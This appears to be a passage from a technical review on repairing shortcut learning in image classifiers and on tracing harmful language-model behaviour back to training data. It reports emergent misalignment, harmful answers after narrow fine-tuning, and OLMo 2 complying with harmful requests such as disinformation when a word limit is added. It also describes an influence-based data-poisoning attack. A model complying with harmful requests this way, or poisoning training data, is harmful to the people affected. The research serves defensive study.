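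E_g is the average over the images in group *g*. In the cats-and-dogs data, suppose the watermark model has a loss of 0.1 in each large group and 3 in each small one, while the animal model has a loss of 0.3 in all four. The watermark model has the lower average loss, 0.158 against 0.3, because the small groups hold only 2% of the images. But its worst-group loss is ten times the animal model's, so group DRO favours the animal model.

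The algorithm gives each group a weight *q_g*, which scales the training steps for that group's images. When a group's loss is high, its weight grows:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · loss_g), then divide all the weights by their sum

Here η controls how fast the weights change. Once a network has memorised its training data, the loss is close to zero in every group and the weights make little difference, so Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or strongly penalise large parameters. Networks also memorise small groups more easily, so Sagawa and colleagues added *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the number of images in the group and *C* is a constant. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, this addition raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Researchers often treat group DRO as an upper bound on worst-group accuracy,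 according to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022).

DFR is a simpler method based on a finding in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) that biased networks often learn the real cue as well as the shortcut. An ordinary network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained with no birds on the "wrong" background reached 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the original test images. The networks could recognise the birds, but their final layer gave the background too much weight. DFR therefore keeps the rest of the network and trains a new final layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%,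 slightly above the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO.

### Results with true group labels

The table gives average group accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for six of the nine cases. Every repair except CFKD used the true group labels.

| Case | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
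| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
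| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases and the highest worst-group accuracy in four. Over all nine, it raised average group accuracy by a mean of 19.4 points, compared with 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for group DRO and 4.2 for DFR. The Follicles figures are imprecise because the test set has only about 150 images.

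Gender in the Blond dataset was the most complex shortcut, since gender is visible in many facial features. CFKD raised average group accuracy by 6.4 points in the symmetric version and 11.0 in the asymmetric one, while no other repair method gained more than 2.4 points in either.

Explanations did not help reliably on asymmetric Camelyon17, a version of the dataset in which healthy tissue images came equally from both hospitals but 98% of the cancer images came from one. CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by almost six points. RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy but not the average. P-ClArC helped, but no more than the two methods without explanations. Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed. The edited images looked plausible to them, but they lacked the expertise to say what a correct edit of a tissue image should look like.

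### How much the teacher contributed

Delzer and Bender used a second network as the teacher in place of a human expert, training it on a version of each dataset with equal groups. A developer who had such a network could use it directly instead of repairing the biased one. Without the teacher network, an expert would have to judge 4,000 edited images, four for each of the 1,000 originals.

Some evidence suggests that people can do this. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tried a human teacher on Squares, with a weaker link between the background and the class. The repair worked, though not as well as with a network as teacher. But anyone can see whether a square is bright, so this does not show that a pathologist could reliably judge edited tissue. A teacher that answered at random reduced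 the classifier's accuracy to chance. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found that repairs using automatic edits were similarly fragile when the validator that accepts or rejects the edits made mistakes.

CFKD also improved accuracy when the shortcut no longer predicted the class at all. Bender and colleagues take this as a sign that the teacher passes on knowledge about other, unknown faults. That knowledge is useful, but some of CFKD's gain may therefore come from the teacher's general skill at the task and not from removing the shortcut under study.

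The other repair methods also had outside help, since they used true group labels, which developers rarely have. CFKD can work even when the small groups contain no examples, and none of the others can. Extra images alone do not explain its success. When Bender and colleagues used the same image generator to add variations that did not target the network's mistakes, average group accuracy on symmetric Squares rose only from 51.1% to 54.9%.

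CFKD's accuracy depends heavily on the method used to produce the edits. On symmetric Camelyon17, it reached 78.7% with its usual method but between 48.4% and 55.3% with three older ones, no better than the unrepaired network. Its lead over DFR was also smaller when Bender and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of UNI, a large model already trained on tissue images. There, CFKD scored 75.2% and DFR 73.6%, compared with 78.7% and 71.9% with a network trained from scratch.

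The comparison is not fully independent either. Bender led the development of CFKD, and the comparison's two authors both worked on the 2025 paper. The two papers report identical average group accuracies for CFKD in all five cases they share, so these figures probably come from the same runs. DFR's scores differ by up to 9.4 points. The largest difference is on Follicles, where DFR scored 73.3% in the earlier paper and 82.7% in the later one.

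### Disadvantages for the other repairs

DFR is meant to use images that the network has not trained on. Delzer and Bender instead gave it a subset of the training images, so that every repair would have the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably made it less effective. On datasets other than Follicles, the subset had only 32 images. In most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and training hardly changed the final layer. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, of which the network initially classified 81.6% correctly, and DFR came second.

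Kirichenko and colleagues compared reused training images with new images on larger datasets. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% with reused images and 92.9% with new ones on Waterbirds, and 80.7% and 88.3% on CelebA. Training the networks from scratch may also have hurt DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet for their main image results. Without pretraining, DFR's worst-group accuracy was only 53.9% on Waterbirds, but still 85.0% on CelebA.

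Group DRO had a similar problem. It normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to repair trained networks, which had often memorised their training images.

The validation data also included only four images from the two small groups combined, too few to choose settings reliably. Delzer and Bender used average group accuracy on these data to choose the settings for every repair except CFKD. A repaired network that is right for half of the images in both small groups would still classify all four validation images correctly one time in 16. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC were affected most because they have many settings to try. On Follicles, the search chose a projection that scored 76.6% on the test data, while another way of computing the concept direction would have given 81.1%. CFKD avoided the problem because it also used its teacher's judgments to choose the final network.

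These choices make the comparison a fair test of what each repair can do with very little data, but not in general. DFR and group DRO have done much better on datasets whose smallest groups are larger.

### Group labels from clustered heatmaps

Delzer and Bender then replaced the true group labels with labels derived from SpRAy's clusters of heatmaps. They could not get usable labels in four of the nine cases. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the boundaries between clusters by hand. They already knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could get the same results.

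The labels were nearly perfect on Squares. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images in a group that should have had ten, and only six of them belonged there. In other cases, the most visible clusters reflected other features, such as a black bar across some Camelyon17 images or the background colour of Blond images. The networks may have used these cues too, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for them and so could not measure the effect of removing them.

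The table shows how average group accuracy changed when SpRAy's labels replaced the true ones.

| Case | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
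| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Most scores fell, and on Follicles the network scored lower after RR-ClArC than before. On Smiling, the wrong labels lowered the score mainly through the validation data, which was used to select the network. One of the 20 RR-ClArC networks with the highest validation scores did about as well on the test data as the best one trained with true labels, but the search selected a much worse one.

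Chance also had a large effect on the Squares results. The two sets of labels were almost the same, yet RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points in one version and P-ClArC lost 9.0 in the other. Differences of a few points between repairs in the earlier table therefore mean little, although CFKD's lead on symmetric Squares is larger than that.

### Finding the affected images without explanations

If a repair only needs to identify the images that go against the shortcut, there may be easier ways to do so than clustering heatmaps. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) blurs every training image and checks whether the trained network's prediction changes. The idea is that a network classifies most images by the shared shortcut, which survives the blur, but has to memorise the exceptions one by one, so their predictions change more easily. The method then splits each class by whether the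 prediction changed and retrains the network with equal weight on each part.

On Waterbirds, the blur changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in the two small groups, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% in the two large ones. Because the large groups have so many more images, just 169 of the 462 flagged images really belonged to a small group. The repair still worked:

| Waterbirds accuracy | Ordinary training | Blur method | True group labels |
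| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land (worst group) | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

The blur method achieved 82% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that true labels gave, without using group labels or explanations. Wrongly flagged images did little harm because they only received more weight than they needed.

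The evidence is limited, however. Kumar tested one dataset with one training run and did not compare the method with published alternatives under the same conditions. The blur also suits Waterbirds, because it removes the details of the bird and keeps the colours of the background. It may work less well when the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a small copyright tag. Waterbirds has 240 training images in its two small groups, compared with 16 in the symmetric datasets on which SpRAy did poorly, so the two results do not show which method is better at finding images in small groups.

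Older methods also find the exceptions without using explanations. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the images that a first model gets wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 86.7%, but it needs validation data with group labels to choose its settings. None of these methods identifies the shortcut, although a developer might find it by looking through the flagged images.

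### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The table shows how much two of the repairs reduced average accuracy. The group DRO results are from Sagawa and colleagues, and the DFR results are from Kirichenko and colleagues. All the networks started with pretrained weights. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Repair and dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
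| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 97.0% → 93.5% | 63.7% → 91.4% |
| Group DRO, CelebA Blond | 94.9% → 92.9% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
| Group DRO, MNLI | 82.8% → 81.4% | 66.4% → 77.7% |
| DFR, Waterbirds | 98.1% → 94.2% | 74.9% → 92.9% |
| DFR, CelebA Blond | 95.3% → 91.3% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| DFR, MNLI | 82.8% → 82.1% | 65.9% → 74.7% |
| DFR, CivilComments | 92.1% → 87.2% | 55.6% → 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by one to five points in these experiments, while worst-group accuracy rose by 9 to 41 points. The trade-off was much less favourable when Kirichenko and colleagues used DFR on a Waterbirds network that had not been trained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy rose from 6.9% to 53.9%, but average accuracy fell from 88.0% to 62.6%.

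Whether a repair appears to lower accuracy also depends on the test set. Kumar reports that overall accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.9% with the blur method and to 92.3% with true labels, on a test set where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. When the same group accuracies are weighted by the groups' shares of the training data, overall accuracy instead falls from 97.0% to 96.0% with the blur method and to 95.3% with true labels.

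Developers can judge whether a repair is worthwhile from a rough estimate of how often the shortcut will fail in use. If a repair loses *a* points on images where the shortcut holds and gains *b* points on images where it fails, it raises overall accuracy when the shortcut fails on more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the images. With true labels, Kumar's network lost 2.9 points on landbirds over land and gained 11.9 on landbirds over water, so the repair helps with landbirds if more than about 20% of them appear over water. For waterbirds, the threshold is about 6% over land. In training, each kind of bird appeared on its unusual background in 5% of its images.

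Repairs based on explanations can also lower accuracy. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) trained classifiers so that their heatmaps highlighted the object and not its surroundings. When the test images resembled the training images, classifiers with better heatmaps generally had lower accuracy, because they could no longer use surroundings that were still informative. Some settings improved both heatmaps and accuracy, and accuracy rose considerably when the test images came from a different distribution. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes repairs in general as often giving up overall performance for modest reductions in shortcut use.

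Delzer and Bender give only group accuracies for the repaired networks, so it is unknown how much CFKD lowers ordinary accuracy. Their plots for Squares suggest that P-ClArC and RR-ClArC improved accuracy on the small groups without reducing it on the large ones, while group DRO introduced some new mistakes in the large groups.

They also study only one shortcut in each dataset. When a dataset has several, a repair that removes one can make a network rely more on another. Alavi proves that, for a simple linear classifier, worst-group accuracy never falls as a repair covers more of the shortcuts, but that accuracy in individual groups can fall.

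## Tracing bad behaviour to the training examples behind it

A developer with group labels knows which images go against a shortcut, but not how much each image contributed to the model's mistakes. Training data attribution estimates that contribution, and most researchers who use it on language models now check the estimates by retraining.

### Influence functions

Training a model means searching for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over *n* examples. Statisticians developed influence functions, mainly in the 1970s, to estimate how the minimising parameters change when one example is given slightly more or less weight. Koh and Liang (2017) applied them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

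Suppose example *z* gets a small extra weight ε. The new parameters minimise:

(1/n) Σ L(z_i; θ) + ε · L(z; θ)

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. The gradient of the average loss was therefore zero at θ̂, and if the parameters move by a small amount Δ, it becomes approximately *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient of the whole expression has to be zero at the new minimum, so, leaving out products of two small quantities:

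HΔ + ε · ∇L(z; θ̂) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹∇L(z; θ̂)

Each example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so removing it means setting ε to −1/*n*. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that loss:

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z; θ̂)

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹∇L(z; θ̂)

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a simple test of the formula. The mean, 4, is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)² over the four numbers. For the number 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the mean by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

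The estimate is too small because the formula divides −6 by *n*, which is 4, while the exact answer divides it by *n* − 1. With four numbers the estimate is 25% too small, but with 10,000 it would be only 0.01% too small. The table shows the effect of removing each number, with 2 as the test example. The test example's loss is 2 before any removal.

| Number removed | Change in mean, estimated | Change in mean, actual | Change in test loss, estimated | Change in test loss, actual |
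| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.50 | +2.50 |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.00 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

The estimate of −3 is impossible, because a loss of 2 can't fall by 3. It comes from treating the loss curve as a straight line. The estimates still put the four numbers in the right order, which is mainly what a developer needs when choosing examples to remove.

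The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a small network that was still changing after 500,000 training steps. They removed the 100 most influential examples one at a time and retrained the network each time. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

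The Hessian also has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so they never build it. Instead, they approximate *H*⁻¹∇L(z_test) once, using products of *H* with vectors, which take little compute. Scoring a training example then requires only its gradient and a dot product.

### Early uses

Koh and Liang created a dataset bias in the hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients, which they used to train a model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children under ten had returned. The team deleted 20 of the others, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misjudged many of the children in the test data. The cause wasn't clear from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked children. But when the team computed how much each training example influenced the prediction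 for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

They also looked for wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter, then checked emails in order of how much removing each one would affect the loss on that same email. This found the flipped labels faster than checking emails at random or starting with those with the highest loss.

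An attacker can use the same mathematics to find the change to a training image that would most increase the loss on a chosen test image. In a task with dogs and fish, the network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Each of those 591 images was then attacked separately. For 57% of them, an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images made the retrained network misclassify the test image. With changes to ten training images, the attack worked on all but one of the 591.

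These results are now mainly of historical interest. In the hospital, spam and dog-and-fish experiments, the team trained either a simple linear model or only the last layer of a network. For such models, the loss does have a single minimum.

### Removing the images that harm the worst group

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses attribution to repair classifiers that rely on shortcuts. A datamodel takes the list of examples a network was trained on and predicts the network's output on one particular input. A linear datamodel gives each available training example *i* a coefficient τ_i and adds up the coefficients of the examples used in training. If τ_i is negative, the network should do better on that input when trained without example *i*.

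To estimate the coefficients, the team used TRAK, a gradient-based method that resembles an influence function. It compresses the gradients with a random projection and averages the results over many networks, in this case 100, each trained on half the data. The repair then has three steps:

1. For each group *g*, average the coefficients over the validation examples in that group. This gives τ(g)_i, the effect of training example *i* on the group.
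2. Combine the groups into one score, *A_i* = Σ w_g · τ(g)_i. The weight *w_g* is proportional to exp(loss_g), so groups on which the network does badly count for more.
3. Remove every training example with a negative score and train again.

Suppose a network has a loss of 0.2 on old men and 2 on old women. The weights are then 0.14 and 0.86. A photograph with a coefficient of +0.3 for old men and −0.1 for old women has a score of 0.14 × 0.3 − 0.86 × 0.1, or about −0.04. The method removes the photograph, although the photograph helps old men three times as much as it harms old women.

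| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | D3M | D3M, no group labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 45.9% | 90.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 72.5% | 89.0% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| MNLI | 67.2% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

D3M needs group labels only for the validation data, while group DRO also needs them for the training data. However, the Waterbirds comparison makes D3M look better than it should, because group DRO scored only 72.5% there but reached 91.4% in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues.

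The version without group labels finds the direction in which the coefficients vary most across validation examples and splits each class along it. This assumes that a neglected group depends on different training examples from the rest. On ImageNet, the method separated pictures of tench held by people from pictures of the fish alone. For MNLI, the team looked at the candidate directions and chose the one that separated sentences with and without negation, so the method was not fully automatic.

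In the age task, the training set had 40,000 examples from the groups that fit the shortcut and 10,000 from those that don't. Balancing them would mean discarding 30,000 images, but removing about 10,000 chosen by score was enough. Many of the worst-scoring images were mislabelled, such as platinum-blond people whose hair the dataset listed as grey. Attribution exposed these labelling errors, which clustering heatmaps would probably miss because a heatmap looks much the same whether the label is right or wrong.

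### Behaviour that no single answer captures

In language models, researchers often want to trace behaviour much broader than a wrong label. In emergent misalignment, for example, narrow fine-tuning leads to harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such answers at rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on insecure code. The effect is convenient for testing attribution because researchers know which training examples they made harmful.

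An ordinary influence function estimates how training examples affected a particular test answer. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours examples that happen to share words with the answer. Their example is a fine-tuned model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. When they grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features, the groups that ordinary influence functions ranked highest concerned legal terms, tax relief and food.

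Concept Influence replaces the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. If *v* is the concept direction for "evil" and *a*(*x*) is the activation for input *x*, that strength is *f_v*(*x*) = *v* · *a*(*x*). The derivation is otherwise the same as before, and the score of a training example *z* is:

score(z) = −∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹∇L(z)

With the minus sign, which the paper leaves out, a positive score means that training on *z* strengthens the concept. Computing the score is slow, but each of these steps makes it cheaper:

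1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the score becomes −vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ ∇ₐL(z), where each *J* contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters.
2. Replace J_test J_trainᵀ with the identity matrix as well. This leaves −v · ∇ₐL(z).
3. The vector −∇ₐL(z) is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer *y* more likely. Replace it with the difference between the activations for *y* and those for the model's own answer *y*′. The result is the projection difference, which earlier work on persona vectors had already used: v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].
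4. Leave out the model's own answer. Only a dot product remains, v · a(x, y), which the team calls the vector filter.

Suppose a training answer has an activation of 4 along *v*, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 3.5. A second training answer has an activation of 2, and the model's own answer has 0. The vector filter ranks the first training answer higher (4 against 2), but the projection difference ranks the second higher (2 against 0.5). The model already gives answers much like the first, so training on it would change the model little.

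| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Ordinary influence functions | 1,161 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude approximating the inverse Hessian. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter because the model has to write its own answer to every training prompt. The two faster methods can both run on the original model before any fine-tuning.

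These shortcuts are loose approximations at best. The second step ignores how the test input and the training input are related, and the third relies on a plausible resemblance rather than a proof. Kowal and colleagues conclude from the correlations between the scores that methods with and without gradients measure different kinds of influence. The retraining checks are therefore better evidence for the shortcuts than the derivation is.

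For those checks, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless examples, and the other half was extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. A second language model then rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring training examples and training again reduced the rating substantially for every dataset, and Concept Influence reduced it most. Conversely, training on only the most influential examples in the insecure-code data gave a rating of about 10, compared with about 1 for training on all of it.

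The methods that need little compute did well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the incorrect maths solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. For another trait, sycophancy, projection difference beat Concept Influence on two of the four datasets.

The team also tried OASST1, a set of real conversations in which people wrote the assistant's replies, 2–3% of which is toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. Even the higher rating is low on a scale of 100, and the filtered result was the best of many combinations of method and data size, so the improvement may be partly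 luck.

### A harmful behaviour from real preference data

Harmful examples that researchers mix into training data on purpose are easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied an accidental fault in OLMo 2 for *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by Goodfire, a company that researches the internal workings of AI models. OLMo 2 is an open language model whose developers released its training data and versions of the model from different stages of training.

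The last stage in the study used a preference dataset and direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. The older approach first trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how DPO avoids the reward model. If π is the best possible model for a reward *r* and π_ref is the starting model, then:

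r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Here β sets how closely the model has to stay to its starting point, and *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels *Z*. The loss for a preferred answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l* is therefore:

−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Minimising the loss makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than under the starting model. Swapping the two labels reverses this effect, while deleting the pair only removes it.

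Before DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the user limited the message to 50 words. The same happened with many other harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, and the effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

Goodfire's method works as follows:

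1. Collect harmful requests that only the later model answers, and only when they come with an instruction about format. A search through 8,000 generated requests produced 150.
2. For each request, feed both models' answers to the earlier model and subtract the activations for its own answer from those for the later model's answer. The average of these differences is the behaviour vector *b*.
3. For each training pair, compute the same kind of difference between the preferred and the rejected answer.
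4. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity, cos(b, a(x, y_w) − a(x, y_l)).

The ranking is similar to projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. Most of the top pairs were requests for crude or sexual content, often with detailed instructions, where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. When the dataset was made, GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and the highest-graded answer became the preferred one.

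For the retraining check, the researchers changed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 and repeated DPO starting from the earlier model. They measured harmful answers to 120 requests taken from real conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
| --- | --- |
| Delete the 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Delete all pairs with an answer from any of four models | 84% |

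The change in the last row is possible because 20 language models wrote the answers, and some wrote more of the suspect ones than others. It is also much less selective, since excluding four models would delete more than a third of the dataset if all 20 had contributed equally.

Deleting the 30,000 pairs did not noticeably change scores for school maths or for following instructions, while swapping their labels slightly lowered the maths score. Both changes slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. The dataset seems to have had a similar problem already. In one of the five lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer refuses a request for a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Whether such a pair is mislabelled is partly a matter of taste.

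The researchers compared their behaviour-vector ranking with two others. One came from GPT-5-mini, which rated how toxic each answer was, and the other from LESS, a gradient-based estimate of influence. The behaviour vector worked best when they deleted 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives did better when they deleted 3,000, the smallest number tested. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing with the behaviour vector, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

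The $30 does not include the cost of finding the behaviour vector. In the search for the 150 requests, two models each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with an instruction about format and 100 times without it. GPT-5-mini rated all 3.2 million answers, which would cost about $2,000 at the price per rating paid for the training pairs. LESS also depended on this search because it used the same 150 requests, but the toxicity ranking did not need it. The behaviour vector is therefore cheap only for someone who already has such examples or plans to use it repeatedly.

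This work also starts from a behaviour people had noticed. Goodfire tried to avoid relying on that knowledge by comparing the two models' answers to ordinary prompts and clustering them with the training pairs. Two clusters showed the later model complying with harmful requests that the earlier one refused, but the researchers don't claim that the clusters alone would have revealed the role of the formatting instructions.

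### Influence compared with a harmfulness score

If the influential examples are the most harmful ones, a program that reads the text could find them without access to the model. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) with WildGuard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, a newer version of OLMo, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They then removed 20% of the data and retrained the model 12 times with different random starting points and data orders.

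| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Here influence contains information that the harmfulness score lacks. But all of the advice was bad, which made the task unusually hard for WildGuard. When the team mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, removing examples by WildGuard's score changed the misalignment rate as much as removing them by influence. WildGuard's score also separated bad advice from good almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence.

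When the team trained on small subsets of the bad advice instead of removing a few examples, WildGuard could also pick out consequential examples. With 10% subsets, the model tended to become more misaligned when WildGuard rated the advice as more harmful, though the trend was mostly weaker than with influence. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20.

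These experiments also suggest why deletion achieved so little. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice made the model at least as misaligned as training on the full dataset. If any small sample can cause the whole effect, deleting the most influential fifth still leaves far more bad advice than is needed to cause it. Kowal and colleagues had an easier task because half of their examples were harmless, so removing half the data could in principle remove everything harmful.

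Influence scores from one model also worked less well for another. For career and education advice, the scores of different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples from OLMo's data using another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than using OLMo's own. So a developer can't safely compute scores once on a small model and reuse them for every larger one. WildGuard's scores don't have this problem, because they don't depend on the model being trained.

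Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain what makes an example influential. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher influence scores, but choosing examples by these properties changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

Correcting a bad answer, unlike deleting it, also gives the model a good answer to learn from. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared the two methods on the same examples. The training data combined 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with as many ordinary chat examples. A language model rewrote a random selection of the bad answers to be accurate and safe. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over three training runs. With no changes to the data, the share was 28.5%.

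| Share of bad advice changed | Deleted | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but those at 25% and 50% were statistically significant. Correction also worked better with a second language model and with bad financial advice. In a separate test, rewording the bad answers without changing their content did not help, so the correct information seems to matter more than the new wording.

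Some of the benefit comes from adding good medical advice of any kind. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to different medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and for correction.

Using a language model to choose which answers to correct worked better than using attribution. Correcting the 685 examples that the language model rated most harmful lowered the rate to 22.3%, while correcting the 685 with the highest attribution scores, 159 of which were harmless, lowered it to 25.1%. Scoring the data by attribution took about 12 hours on a high-end processor, and checking the scores took 20 more training runs, whereas the language model's ratings cost a few dollars.

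Correct examples can also repair a model that has already learned from the bad ones. Brief further training on corrected answers reduced the rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions worked equally well. The same amount of training on ordinary chat reduced it only to 14.9%.

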